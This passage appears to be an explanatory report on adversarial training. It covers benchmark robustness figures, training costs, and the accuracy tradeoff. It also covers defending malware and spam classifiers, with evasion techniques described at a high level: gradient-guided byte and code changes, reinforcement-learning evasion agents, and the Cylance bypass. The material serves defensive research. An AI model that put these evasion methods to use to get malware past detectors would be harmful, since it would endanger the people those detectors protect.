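*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July 2026 comparison of robust models with ordinary ones, gives a higher figure for the top of the table. It names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes an operator that designers insert into a network after adversarial training, and it reports that the operator raised the underlying model's AutoAttack score from 73.71% to 75.28%. But the operator also interferes with gradients. An attack fitted to the operator, which replaced it with a smoother approximation when computing the gradient, reduced accuracy to 73.10%, slightly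 below the score of the model without it. RobustBench therefore ranks MeanSparse second. Fitted attacks also eliminated the gain in two other cases. When researchers added the operator to a 2023 model, its score rose from 71.07% to 72.08% under AutoAttack but fell to 68.94% under the fitted attack. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench shows an apparent rise from 42.67% to 44.78%, but a score of 42.25% under the fitted attack.

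Wu and colleagues' transformer has the highest robust accuracy of the models above, but it is not in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table, and its figure comes from AutoAttack alone. It is a standard transformer with no added component that disturbs the gradients, so there is less reason to expect a large drop under other attacks. The newest of the 98 models that Bunzel took from this part of the leaderboard dates from 2024. Work from 2026, such as that by Pan and by Gonçalves and colleagues, is mostly on small networks trained without extra data, whose robust accuracy is still around 50%.

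In Zhang and colleagues' terms, the top model on RobustBench has a natural error of about 6% and a boundary error of about 20%. An attacker with full knowledge of the model can therefore make it misclassify about one in five of the test images it normally gets right, without changing any colour value by more than 8 out of 255. Attacks succeed on more images when the task is harder. On CIFAR-100, for example, the leading model has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy.

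## What adversarial training costs

Adversarial training takes extra computing time at every retraining, and it usually lowers accuracy on unmanipulated inputs for as long as the classifier is in use. The finished classifier runs no slower than an ordinary one of the same size. By contrast, *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) reports that randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of each input and takes a vote, usually needs several thousand predictions per input.

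### Computing time

Computing a gradient takes a forward pass through the network to get the loss and a backward pass to get the slopes. Ordinary training does this once per batch, to update the weights. Adversarial training with a K-step PGD search does it K more times, because each step needs a new gradient at the point where the last step ended. This makes K + 1 gradient computations per batch instead of one, or eight for the usual seven-step search and eleven for ten steps.

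Measured times are slightly lower, probably because some work, such as loading images, doesn't grow with K. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that training a wide network on CIFAR-10 took 780 minutes with ordinary training and 5,418 minutes with seven-step PGD training, 6.9 times as long. On CIFAR-100, two-step training took 2.5 times as long as ordinary training, and seven-step training took 6.4 times as long.

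*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* gives a much higher figure, 100 to over 1,000 times the computation of an ordinary model. The inner search alone cannot explain that, since a hundredfold increase would take 99 steps. Larger networks, synthetic data and repeated tuning runs can all add computation, so a buyer given such a multiple should ask what it includes.

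### Cheaper variants

Shafahi and colleagues' "free" adversarial training builds its attack from the backward pass that training already uses to compute the gradient for the weights. The same pass can also produce the gradient for the input with almost no extra computation. The method uses both gradients at once, updating the weights to lower the loss and the perturbation to raise it. One such update makes a weak attack, so the method repeats each batch m times in a row and carries the perturbation over to the next batch. It also divides the number of passes through the dataset by m, which keeps the total computation close to that of ordinary training.

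Repeating each batch m times makes training less varied. At m = 8, the network trains on each batch eight times in a row but goes through the whole dataset only an eighth as often. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 91.45% at m = 2 to 83.94% at m = 10. Robust accuracy rose from 33% to about 46% at m = 8 and then stopped improving.

"Fast" training, from Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, takes one FGSM step from a random starting point. It needs two passes per batch, one for the attack and one for the weights. Wong and colleagues also applied general techniques for quick training, such as lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, to all three methods:

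| Training on CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Shafahi and colleagues* | | | |
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Seven-step PGD | 87.25% | 45.53% | 5,418 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.33% | 785 |
| *Wong and colleagues, with quick-training techniques* | | | |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |
| Free, m = 8 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
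| Fast, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |

The two groups used different networks and test attacks, so only comparisons within each half are fair. In the lower half, fast training took less than a fifth as long as PGD training, but its robust accuracy was 4.6 points lower. The quick-training techniques matter at least as much as the choice of attack, since they cut even seven-step PGD training to just over an hour.

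These savings made adversarial training more practical on larger datasets. Earlier teams had used 53 or 128 graphics processors to train robust ImageNet models. Shafahi and colleagues used four for two days, and Wong and colleagues reached 43% robust accuracy in 12 hours, though only against perturbations of up to 2/255, half the usual limit.

Fast training is less reliable. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy was 0.00% when the search started from the unaltered image, and also when the step was 16/255 instead of 10/255. This is the catastrophic overfitting described earlier, and a random start does not cure it. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that a random start only postponed the collapse, from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. According to *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), a random start also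 fails at larger perturbation budgets. That paper attributes the benefit of a random start to a shorter average perturbation, because a one-step attack is more accurate over a shorter distance.

Preventing the collapse can take as much compute as fast training saves. *SORA* points out that several remedies need separate tuning for each dataset and network. A fast run takes two passes per batch and seven-step PGD takes eight, so four trial runs use as much compute as one PGD run with the same number of epochs. *SORA* proposes a warning signal that needs almost no extra compute, based on comparing the input gradients before and after the attack step. In an FGSM run on CIFAR-10, the two gradients began to diverge about 50 batches before the gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy became visible. Pan's fast method stays stable by resetting the weights after a drop in robustness. On CIFAR-100, it scored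 27.15% under AutoAttack, 0.25 points more than multi-step training, with about half the compute.

Selective training keeps the multi-step search but attacks only some of the examples in each batch. In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) attack a quarter of the examples, favouring those close to the decision boundary, and train on both the altered quarter and the whole unaltered batch. With ten steps, this should take about 3.75 passes per batch instead of 11: 2.5 for the attack, 0.25 for training on the altered quarter and one for the unaltered batch. The measured saving on CIFAR-10 was much smaller. Training time fell by about 22%, from 255.62 to 198.53 minutes, although the paper describes this as nearly a twofold reduction.

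The robustness results also need caution. The selective model scored 40.25% under a 40-step PGD attack, compared with 38.02% for full PGD training and 30.23% for attacking a random quarter of the data. But an undefended network kept 11.55% accuracy under the same attack, when such networks normally fall to about zero, which suggests the test was weak. The full PGD baseline also looks weak, because Pan and Yao's PGD-trained ResNet-18 reached 44.33% under the harder AutoAttack. Ye and colleagues name AutoAttack in their set-up but report no scores for it. The experiment supports choosing examples near the boundary over choosing them at random, but it is poor evidence that attacking a quarter of the data is as good as attacking all of it.

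### Accuracy on honest inputs

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy without saying what an ordinary model would have scored. Bunzel's VanillaBench supplies the missing comparison for all 186 robust models on four RobustBench leaderboards. It compares each model with several baselines, including the best and the median ordinary models on public leaderboards, the best available in the year of publication, and an ordinary model of the same or a similar architecture. The mean results are:

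| Leaderboard | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Points below matched architecture | Points below best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 | 12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 | 29.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 | 17.88 |

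(These figures come from the paper's tables, which are safer than its figure captions. One caption puts every robust CIFAR-10 model at or below 64% clean accuracy, which is impossible with a mean of 87.49%.)

The matched comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training, because the best ordinary models often use newer designs. It is still approximate, because 94 of the 184 models that Bunzel could match have no published ordinary accuracy for their exact architecture. For those, Bunzel used a related network. The popular WideResNet-70-16, for instance, is matched with the much smaller WideResNet-40-8.

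One of these substitutions seems to be wrong for CIFAR-100. Bunzel reports that the leading CIFAR-100 model has 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its substitute. The substitute's accuracy would then be 95.34%, exactly the figure the paper gives for the same network on the easier CIFAR-10. The 17.47-point gap is therefore probably too large. With exact matches only, the mean gaps range from 4.0 to 14.0 points, and 14.0 is the better estimate for CIFAR-100.

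Other choices make the loss in clean accuracy look smaller than it is. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ group trained on extra data, which tends to raise clean accuracy, while the matched baselines mostly come from standard training. For ImageNet, Bunzel used the ordinary networks as originally published instead of versions with improved training recipes.

The loss of clean accuracy has shrunk over time. The mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024. On CIFAR-10, the mean peaked at 93.16% in 2023. But the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ group still average 5.85 points below the best ordinary model, and the ten most robust ImageNet models average 13.06 points below.

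### Whether the loss is inevitable

A defender can expect the loss in accuracy to keep shrinking if it comes from today's methods, but no better method will remove a loss that comes from the task itself. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task where the loss remains even with unlimited data.

Each input in the example has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each averaging 0.03 in the direction of the label, with noise of standard deviation 1. One weak feature is almost useless alone, but averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise to 0.01, so the sign of the average matches the label more than 99% of the time. An attacker who shifts each weak feature by 0.06 against the label reverses the average, and the accuracy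 of a classifier that relies on it falls below 1%. The same shift is too small to change the sign of the strong feature.

This conflict applies to every classifier. Suppose an input has the label +1 and a correct strong feature, and an attacker makes its weak features point to −1. It then looks just like an unmodified input with the label −1 and a wrong strong feature. A classifier that labels the unmodified input correctly must therefore mislabel the attacked one. Strong features are correct 19 times as often as they are wrong (95% against 5%), so a classifier with a clean error rate of δ can have a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. At 99% clean accuracy, robust accuracy is at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

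Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern in real images. Adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy when there were few training examples, most clearly on handwritten digits, but lowered it when they used the full datasets.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that image datasets lack the overlap that this example depends on. They measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between any two training images with different labels. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.212 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost seven times the usual attack budget of 0.031. An attacker can change each image by at most the budget, so two classes remain separate if the distance between them is more than twice the budget. All four datasets met this condition after the researchers excluded a few duplicates and very noisy images from two of them.

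They also prove that whenever classes are this far apart, assigning each input to the nearest class gives a perfectly accurate and robust classifier. If every point of one class is at least 2r from every point of another, moving an input by less than r cannot make it closer to the wrong class than to its own. In the example by Tsipras and colleagues, the noise has no upper limit, so the classes overlap and the theorem doesn't apply. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) makes a different objection, that the altered inputs in the example are not adversarial examples under its definition. The attack makes the weak features look like genuine features of the other class.

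The proof shows that a robust classifier exists but not how to find one from a limited number of examples. The separation test is also fairly easy to pass, because the ℓ∞ distance between two CIFAR-10 images is large if even one of their 3,072 colour values differs a lot. Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that learning is the obstacle. Their adversarially trained network classified about 93% of attacked training images correctly but only 43.51% of attacked test images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to discourage memorisation, raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.58% to 52.32% for one version of TRADES, without lowering clean accuracy. It did not improve the robust accuracy of plain adversarial training.

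Prach and Lampert's theorem explains how both sides can be partly right. They describe tasks in which a perfect robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, yet learning the robust one takes an impossible amount of data. Each input is a string of +1s and −1s, and an arbitrary lookup table assigns a label to every possible string. One additional feature holds a tiny copy of the label. An ordinary classifier reads the copy and is always right, but an attacker can erase the copy, so a robust classifier has to learn the table. For 50,000 training examples, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, their construction uses strings of 22 values, so the table has about 4.2 million entries. The examples cover at most 1.2% of the entries, and any classifier can only guess the labels of the rest.

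Prach and Lampert found a milder version of the same problem in real images. Ordinary networks could classify images well using directions in the data that contain only a tiny part of the variation between images. Small changes to an image can wipe out the information in these directions, so a robust classifier cannot rely on them. More training data reliably improved robustness on all three datasets they tested. Their experiments used networks that limit how fast the output can change as the input changes, rather than adversarial training, but the large gains from synthetic images described earlier suggest that more data helps adversarial training too.

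Researchers still disagree about why accuracy falls. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) cites another explanation, by Nakkiran, that the class of models is too simple. For standard image benchmarks at the usual budgets, the evidence suggests that more data and better models can reduce the loss. This may not hold for other inputs or larger budgets. Defenders can run Yang and colleagues' distance test on their own data. If examples with different true labels lie within twice the budget of each other, some loss may be unavoidable.

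### A break-even calculation

A robust model pays for itself when the attacks it stops are worth more than the honest inputs it newly gets wrong. Let p be the share of inputs that are attacks, R the robust accuracy and z the clean accuracy lost. Let a missed attack cost c times as much as an error on an honest input. If the undefended model fails every attack, the defence pays when:

p × R × c > (1 − p) × z

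The means for the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard are R = 53.44% and z = 7.59%. If both kinds of error do equal harm (c = 1), p must exceed 7.59 / (7.59 + 53.44), or about 12.4%. If a missed attack does 100 times as much harm (c = 100), the threshold falls to about 0.14%. With c = 1, the threshold is 4.4% for the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 leaderboard and 15.4% for ImageNet.

For example, suppose a service receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks. The defence stops about 53 of the attacks and causes about 751 new errors among the 9,900 honest inputs. It is worth using only if a missed attack does at least 14 times as much harm as an error on an honest input.

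These thresholds depend on several assumptions:

- Attackers have full knowledge of the model and stay within the budget. An attacker with less knowledge would often fail against the undefended model too, which leaves less for the defence to gain.
- The model is average. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in VanillaBench's ℓ∞ group, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, has a clean accuracy 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary model, so its equal-cost threshold is about 7.3%.
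- All errors on honest inputs cost the same. Blocking a legitimate payment may cost far more than mislabelling a holiday photo.
- The share of attacks stays the same whether or not the defence is in place.

The calculation also leaves out the cost of training. That cost is fixed for each version of the model, so the cost per input falls as a service handles more inputs. The total number of errors caused by the loss of accuracy, however, grows with the number of legitimate inputs.

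### The case against paying for robustness

Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most organisations face too few attacks to reach the threshold, even though their own formula sets it lower. The formula assumes that a robust model is as accurate on attacks as on honest inputs. With equal costs, it simplifies to A × p = z, where A is the ordinary model's accuracy. If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, a robust model may lose no more than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. For the CIFAR-10 averages above, the formula gives a threshold of about 8.0% instead of 12.4%.

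They give two main reasons. First, attackers often have easier options. Someone who can secretly alter a medical scan can probably alter the patient's record, and a malware author can hide a program's contents with standard packing tools. Second, attackers with imperfect knowledge fail more often. Raff, Benaroch and Farris cite a study in which such attackers succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge. If an undefended model already stops two-thirds of attacks, and missed attacks and errors on ordinary inputs are equally harmful, even a perfect defence that lowered accuracy by 7.59 points would break even only if attacks made up 18.7% of inputs.

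Second, other measures may cost less. A service can require a credit card or an access key, add hand-written rules, or retrain every quarter so that old attacks stop working. In one of the researchers' eight case studies, fraudsters used stolen photos and deepfakes to get past facial recognition at a Chinese government tax office and obtained $77 million through false invoices. The researchers recommend in-person registration and a cryptographic key instead of a more robust face classifier.

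They also recommend having experts label a random sample of inputs, which gives an estimate of p for the break-even calculation. If the experts find no attacks among 3,000 inputs, the true share is probably below 0.1%. This works only if the experts can recognise an attack.

However, much of the argument depends on the researchers' judgement. They inferred rough values such as "low" and "large", then used them to sort combinations of attack and attacker knowledge into categories such as "realistic" and "impractical". Their conclusion is about the average company, and they make exceptions for governments, banks and successful suppliers of models that other companies build on.

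### Systems with a standing adversary

The strongest reply concerns systems under constant attack, such as malware detectors and fraud filters, where the share of inputs that are attacks depends on the defence. Once an attacker finds a trick that works, they can reuse or sell it, so attacks that are rare today may be common next month. A missed attack may also do far more harm than an ordinary error. A lender who approves an honest borrower by mistake may still be repaid, but a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad.

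One of the case studies supports this reply. Outsiders studied the antivirus product Cylance, worked out which text strings its list of trusted software relied on, and inserted those strings into malicious files, which the product then judged harmless. Restricting access was impractical because antivirus companies sell their products to the public, and anyone can reverse-engineer a copy. Raff, Benaroch and Farris call robust machine learning one of the only viable options in this case.

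An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt had an independent 53.44% chance of being caught, an attacker with five different malicious files would get at least one past the classifier about 96% of the time. Adversarial training at this level makes attacks harder but does not keep a persistent attacker out, so its value depends on how much each failed attempt hurts the attacker.

The break-even threshold also depends on robust accuracy against the attacks people actually use. If a model trained against faint pixel changes stopped only 5% of real attacks and still lost 7.59 points of clean accuracy, the threshold would rise from 12.4% to about 60% when missed attacks and errors on clean inputs are equally harmful. If missed attacks were 100 times as harmful, it would be about 1.5%, roughly ten times the earlier figure for that case.

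## Adversarial training for malware and spam classifiers

An image can change slightly in any direction and still show the same thing, so a small region around each training example is a sensible set of permitted perturbations. Programs and emails have no such region. The min-max objective still applies to them, but the permitted set consists of every version of the original file that an attacker could produce without breaking it. The defender has to work out what belongs in that set and then search it.

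### Why the image recipe does not carry over

A program file is a sequence of bytes, whose values from 0 to 255 are codes rather than quantities. In ordinary Windows programs, 116 can mean "jump if equal" and 117 "jump if not equal". A classifier that takes raw bytes as input therefore looks up each value in a table of learned vectors, called embeddings. A gradient shows which way to move a vector to raise the loss, but the moved vector usually doesn't match any byte's, so the attacker has to use the byte with the nearest vector. The same problem arises with words in an email.

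As described earlier, the altered program must also still run, and checking this makes training examples slow to produce. Researchers often limit the changes by capping growth in file size at 1%, 3% or 5%, but real attackers have little reason to stay under the cap.

Malware also changes, so a detector trained on last year's samples gradually gets worse at recognising new ones, a problem researchers call concept drift. Its owner has to keep retraining it, and each update may undo some of the robustness gained from adversarial training.

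Adversarial training looked promising for malware despite these obstacles. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018) applied the min-max objective to programs described by yes-or-no features, and used altered programs that still worked. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) tested twelve attacks and four defences. Most defences borrowed from image classification did poorly, and adversarial training was the exception.

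### Training on working programs

Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, extended the method to classifiers that read a file's raw bytes. Their main model, MalConv, is a neural network that reads up to 2 MB. They used three attacks, all guided by the model's gradients. One swaps instructions for equivalent ones, another moves pieces of code and fills the gaps with instructions that do nothing, and the third appends bytes to the end of the file.

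The main obstacle was computing time. In earlier work, the instruction-swapping attack had taken an average of 4,424 seconds per file. At that speed, one pass through the training data, which needed 55,000 batches with four altered files in each, would have taken about 31 years. Lucas and colleagues limited the code-changing attacks to ten rounds of changes per file instead of 200, fixed slow parts of the attack code and spread the work over more than 140 parallel processes. A pass then took between one and ten days.

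They tested each model on 100 malicious files it had not seen, and let the attacks run for up to 200 rounds. An attack succeeded if it pushed a file's score below the threshold at which the model wrongly flags 0.1% of benign files. The main reported result was that the success rate of the code-moving attack fell from 90% to 5%, but these figures don't seem comparable. The 90% is an average over three file-size budgets, while a follow-up paper lists 5% for the smallest budget only, where the original model's rate was 78%. Averaged over all three budgets, the rate fell from 90% to about 8%, which is still a large drop.

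The follow-up, Lucas, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, compares the most robust model from each kind of training. The attack columns below give success rates when the file may grow by 5%, except that instruction swapping has no size budget:

| Trained on | Swapping instructions | Moving code | Appending bytes | Unaltered malware detected | Processor time |
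|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 26% | 99% | 95% | 96% | – |
| Swapping instructions | 7% | 88% | 94% | 96% | 341 days |
| Moving code | 13% | 11% | 71% | 93% | 117 days |
| Appending bytes | 19% | 80% | 50% | 87% | 6 days |
| All three | 13% | 21% | 33% | 91% | 173 days |
| Blocks of misleading bytes (GreedyBlock) | 10% | 16% | 17% | 96% | 11 days |

Training on instruction swapping left the model almost as vulnerable to appended bytes as before. Training on moved code partly protected it against appended bytes, probably because both attacks insert runs of bytes chosen to mislead the classifier. The model trained on all three attacks correctly classified 49% of files altered by a mixture of other changes not used in its training, compared with 23% for the original model.

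Training on altered files helped much less when the alterations were random. In the 2023 experiments, training with random code moves reduced the success rate of the code-moving attack from 90% to 78%, while training with gradient-guided moves reduced it to 13%. Training with random instruction swaps gave no protection. Even a less thorough attack helped when used in training, since a single round of guided code moves per file cut the success rate to 30%, compared with 9% for ten rounds.

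Models trained on files enlarged by only 1% resisted attacks that added 5% about as well as models trained on the larger additions. A larger training budget could even do harm. When the researchers trained on appended bytes at all three budgets, detection of ordinary malware fell from 96% to 17%.

### Training on files that cannot run

The last row of the table comes from a method that does not require its training examples to be working programs. GreedyBlock finds the stretches of a file that most influence the classifier's answer and overwrites them with bytes that push the classifier toward the wrong answer. The resulting files are usually not valid programs, but the classifier can still learn from them because it never runs its inputs. The method also applies dropout to both the input and the network, which discourages the classifier from relying on a few bytes.

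GreedyBlock took about a sixteenth of the processor time needed to train on all three attacks. The strongest attacker succeeded against it 17% of the time instead of 33%, and it detected ordinary malware as often as the original model. The result probably overstates its robustness somewhat, because the researchers trained 375 models with different settings and picked the most robust using the same 100 files on which they scored it. The test also covers only 32-bit Windows programs that are unpacked, meaning their contents are not compressed or encrypted.

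An earlier version of the method scattered the misleading bytes through the file. It was even faster, but the strongest attack still succeeded 79% of the time. Grouping the bytes into blocks makes the training files look more like the output of real attacks, which may explain much of the improvement. But the new version also altered fewer examples per batch and trained for longer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the blocks.

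### Training on what an attacker can reach

In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) instead recommend training on every alteration that a threat analysis identifies as possible for a working program, and on no others. They report that perturbations computed from gradients are irrelevant to defending against real attackers, because most of these perturbations do not correspond to any program.

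AutoRobust is a method for adversarially training a malware classifier of a type used in a commercial antivirus product. The classifier reads a report of what a program did in a sandbox, an isolated machine for running suspicious files, including which files it opened and which system settings it changed. To attack the classifier, AutoRobust trains an agent by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and learns from a reward for success. The agent chooses the kind of change, the part of the report to alter, and the text to use. It can add entries of any kind and replace most kinds, but it cannot remove any, because that might require rewriting the program. AutoRobust then adds the altered reports to the training data with their correct labels, retrains the classifier, and runs the agent's attack again.

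After several rounds, the attack success rate fell from about 100% to about 0%. Running every altered program in the sandbox for 150 seconds would have taken about seven years, so the researchers edited the reports directly, which took 45 hours. Defenders can do this because they only need reports that a real program could produce, whereas an attacker needs the program itself.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also prove that a model resists a given set of alterations with probability p exactly when the best possible attacker's expected reward is 1 − p. Because the reward is 1 for an evasion and 0 otherwise, this nearly restates the definition of robustness. It is still useful because it gives the defender a quantity to estimate, although, as with any measure of robust accuracy, there may be a better attacker than the one used for the estimate. The malware also came from only three families,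 which the researchers chose because it acts maliciously even without a network connection.

GreedyBlock's success suggests that training examples don't always have to be feasible. The two studies used different kinds of classifier, so neither refutes the other. Both results may be explained by a requirement that training examples change the classifier's input in the way a real attack would, whether or not the altered files could run. If so, a defender who lacks the resources to build working programs can still train usefully, but has to test the trained classifier against attacks that do produce them.

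### The skill of the training attacker

Two attackers with the same tools can produce very different training examples. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *REPLICANT* on Android malware, using pieces of code transplanted from benign apps. One attacker used Pierazzi and colleagues' method, which at each step adds the piece that lowers the detector's score most. The other, REPLICANT, uses reinforcement learning to learn a general strategy that it can reuse on new apps and detectors. When the target returned only a label, REPLICANT evaded seven detectors 78.8% of the time on average.

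Both attackers had full access to the model in the defence experiments. After the model was trained against REPLICANT, each attacker succeeded less than 17% of the time. Training against the step-by-step attacker left the model more than five times as vulnerable to REPLICANT. Both attackers had the same code available, so the difference came from how they chose and combined it. A likely explanation is that always taking the best next step exposes the model to a narrower range of altered apps.

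The protection weakened as McFadden and colleagues gave the attacker pieces of code that the defender had not used in training. In practice, attackers can collect new benign apps at any time, while the defender's collection of code dates from the last training run.

### Retraining as malware changes

The models discussed so far must also remain robust after updates. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) examines AdvDA, a Windows malware detector designed for regular updates. AdvDA learns from many older labelled files and a few new ones. One part of the network is trained to tell old files from new, while another learns features that make this impossible, so that what the detector learns from the old files also applies to the new.

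The researchers attacked the detector after each of five monthly updates. The first attack, PGD, changed the classifier's input numbers directly, without requiring that the result match any real program. It succeeded 100% of the time against the undefended detector. The second attack, MalGuise, rearranged the flow of real programs while preserving their function, with access only to the detector's score. It succeeded 13% of the time.

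They then fine-tuned the detector on altered inputs. Against PGD, altering only the new files left the attack with a success rate of 28.6%, while altering both old and new files brought it as low as 3.2%. Against MalGuise, altering only the new files reduced the attack's success rate to 5.1%, with little loss in ordinary detection. Altering the old files as well reduced it to 3.2%, but malware detection dropped by 32–44% and training took 76.8 times as long.

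Models trained on PGD gained nothing against MalGuise, and those trained on MalGuise remained fully vulnerable to PGD. The MalGuise result is more relevant for protecting real computers, because PGD's altered inputs may not correspond to any file. It is also less dramatic, because the undefended detector already stopped 87% of MalGuise attacks.

Many malware teams update their models with active learning, in which analysts label the files the model is least sure about and the model trains on those labels. McFadden and colleagues found that this restored the accuracy that adversarially trained Android detectors had lost to drift, but made them less robust. A modified procedure, robust active learning, preserved both accuracy and robustness. A defender who updates a hardened model should repeat the attack tests after each update, because the model can do well on new malware even if it has become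 less robust.

### Spam filters and the size of the model

An altered spam message has to remain readable but, unlike altered malware, doesn't have to run, so training examples are easier to make. This allows experiments across many model sizes. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) used public results from one such set of experiments to examine whether larger classifiers take more resources to defend. The data came from Howe and colleagues, who had adversarially trained spam classifiers built from Pythia, a family of open language models all trained on the same text.

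The eight classifiers ranged from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters (the network's weights). In each round of adversarial training, a gradient-guided search altered 200 messages, and the classifier then trained on a mix of 1,000 altered and unaltered messages. Canale totaled the computation, including the search, until the attack success rate was 10% or less at two consecutive checks. Accuracy on unaltered messages also had to stay within two percentage points of its starting value.

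All 16 runs, two per model size, reached the target. The computation needed for the defence grew in proportion to N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. Doubling the model's size thus increased this computation by about 50%, and the roughly 340-fold increase across the full range of sizes increased it about 33-fold. Every Pythia model was originally trained on the same amount of text, so the computation used for that training is proportional to N. The defence's computation therefore fell from about 0.3% of the original training computation for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

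The exponent is less certain than the interval suggests, because the training procedure changed with model size. The smallest model trained for 60 rounds and the largest for five, and the training attack grew stronger over those rounds. Small models therefore spent longer training against weak attacks, which may have inflated their costs and made the exponent too low. For the four smallest models, which shared one procedure, the estimate is 0.25, but the interval (−0.37 to 0.87) is too wide to be very informative. The classifiers also faced the same type of attack in testing as in training.

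Howe and colleagues also trained classifiers on messages with randomly chosen changes. No model of any size reached the 10% target against the gradient-guided attack, on spam or the three other text tasks. The attack's lowest success rates were between 15% and 35%. As with random code changes in malware, more computation did not make up for a weak training attack.

### Classifiers that cannot be talked down

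Adversarial training protected these classifiers mainly against the attacks they trained on and others that resembled them. A *monotone* classifier offers protection that doesn't depend on examples of the attack. Its malice score can never fall when someone adds content. If S is the set of features in a file and A is any set of added features, then:

score(S ∪ A) ≥ score(S)

A malicious file that the classifier already flags will therefore stay flagged, no matter how much harmless material the attacker adds or how well they know the model. Additions matter because they are usually safer for a malware author than deletions. Spammers also used additions, padding messages with "good words" common in legitimate email.

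Attackers can evade ordinary classifiers by adding harmless features, because these can have negative weights and enough of them outweigh the malicious features. If the designer forbids negative weights, adding features cannot lower the score.

However, a monotone classifier cannot use any feature as evidence that an app is legitimate. For example, permission to send text messages is suspicious in a torch app but normal in a messaging app, and the classifier cannot lower an app's score based on features that show it is for messaging. If malware differs from legitimate apps only by lacking such features, the classifier cannot catch it without also flagging the legitimate apps.

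Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, tried to reduce this drawback with a design called MalSets. It converts each feature of an app, such as a permission or a web address, into a list of numbers and keeps the largest value in each position across all features. For example, features with the values (3, 0) and (1, 2) combine to (3, 2). Adding a feature with the values (0, 1) changes nothing, and no addition can reduce either number. The final score is a sum of these values with non-negative weights, so adding features cannot lower it either.

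MalSets can also use features that did not exist when it was trained, because a general text encoder converts any string into numbers. Standard detectors ignore any feature outside a fixed list. In the researchers' data, 85% of the distinct strings in the later period had not appeared in the training year.

The researchers used 224,965 Android apps from Google Play. They trained the models on apps from 2021, updated them every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested them over 30 months from July 2022. Five attacks transplanted up to 100 pieces of benign code into each malicious app, choosing the pieces in ways that ranged from random to fully informed. None of the attacks made a fully monotone model miss a malicious app it had previously detected. The fully informed attack succeeded at least 95.7% of the time against all but one of the existing non-monotone detectors, and 64.4% of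 the time against the other.

The table shows what this protection costs. It uses the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. In the middle column, the attacker altered every malicious app, and the altered apps could enter the monthly retraining:

| Type of model | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, all malware altered | Monotone, either case |
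|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 0.0 | 23.6 |
| Boosted decision trees | 38.1 | 9.1 | 23.9 |
| Neural network on a fixed feature list | 37.5 | 17.4 | 13.1 |
| MalSets design | 48.1 | 36.7 | 38.4 |

MalSets has the best monotone score, but it is 9.7 points below the same design without the constraint. When the attacker altered all malware, the monotone version led by only 1.7 points, because the unconstrained version learned from the altered apps that analysts labelled. The lead grew to 8.1 points when the attacker kept altering each app until the unconstrained version misclassified it so confidently that the app was not sent to an analyst. The constraint is thus most valuable where attacks are common and attackers know how to keep their apps from being sent to analysts. The neural network in the third row did worse with the constraint than without it, even when the attacker altered all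 malware.

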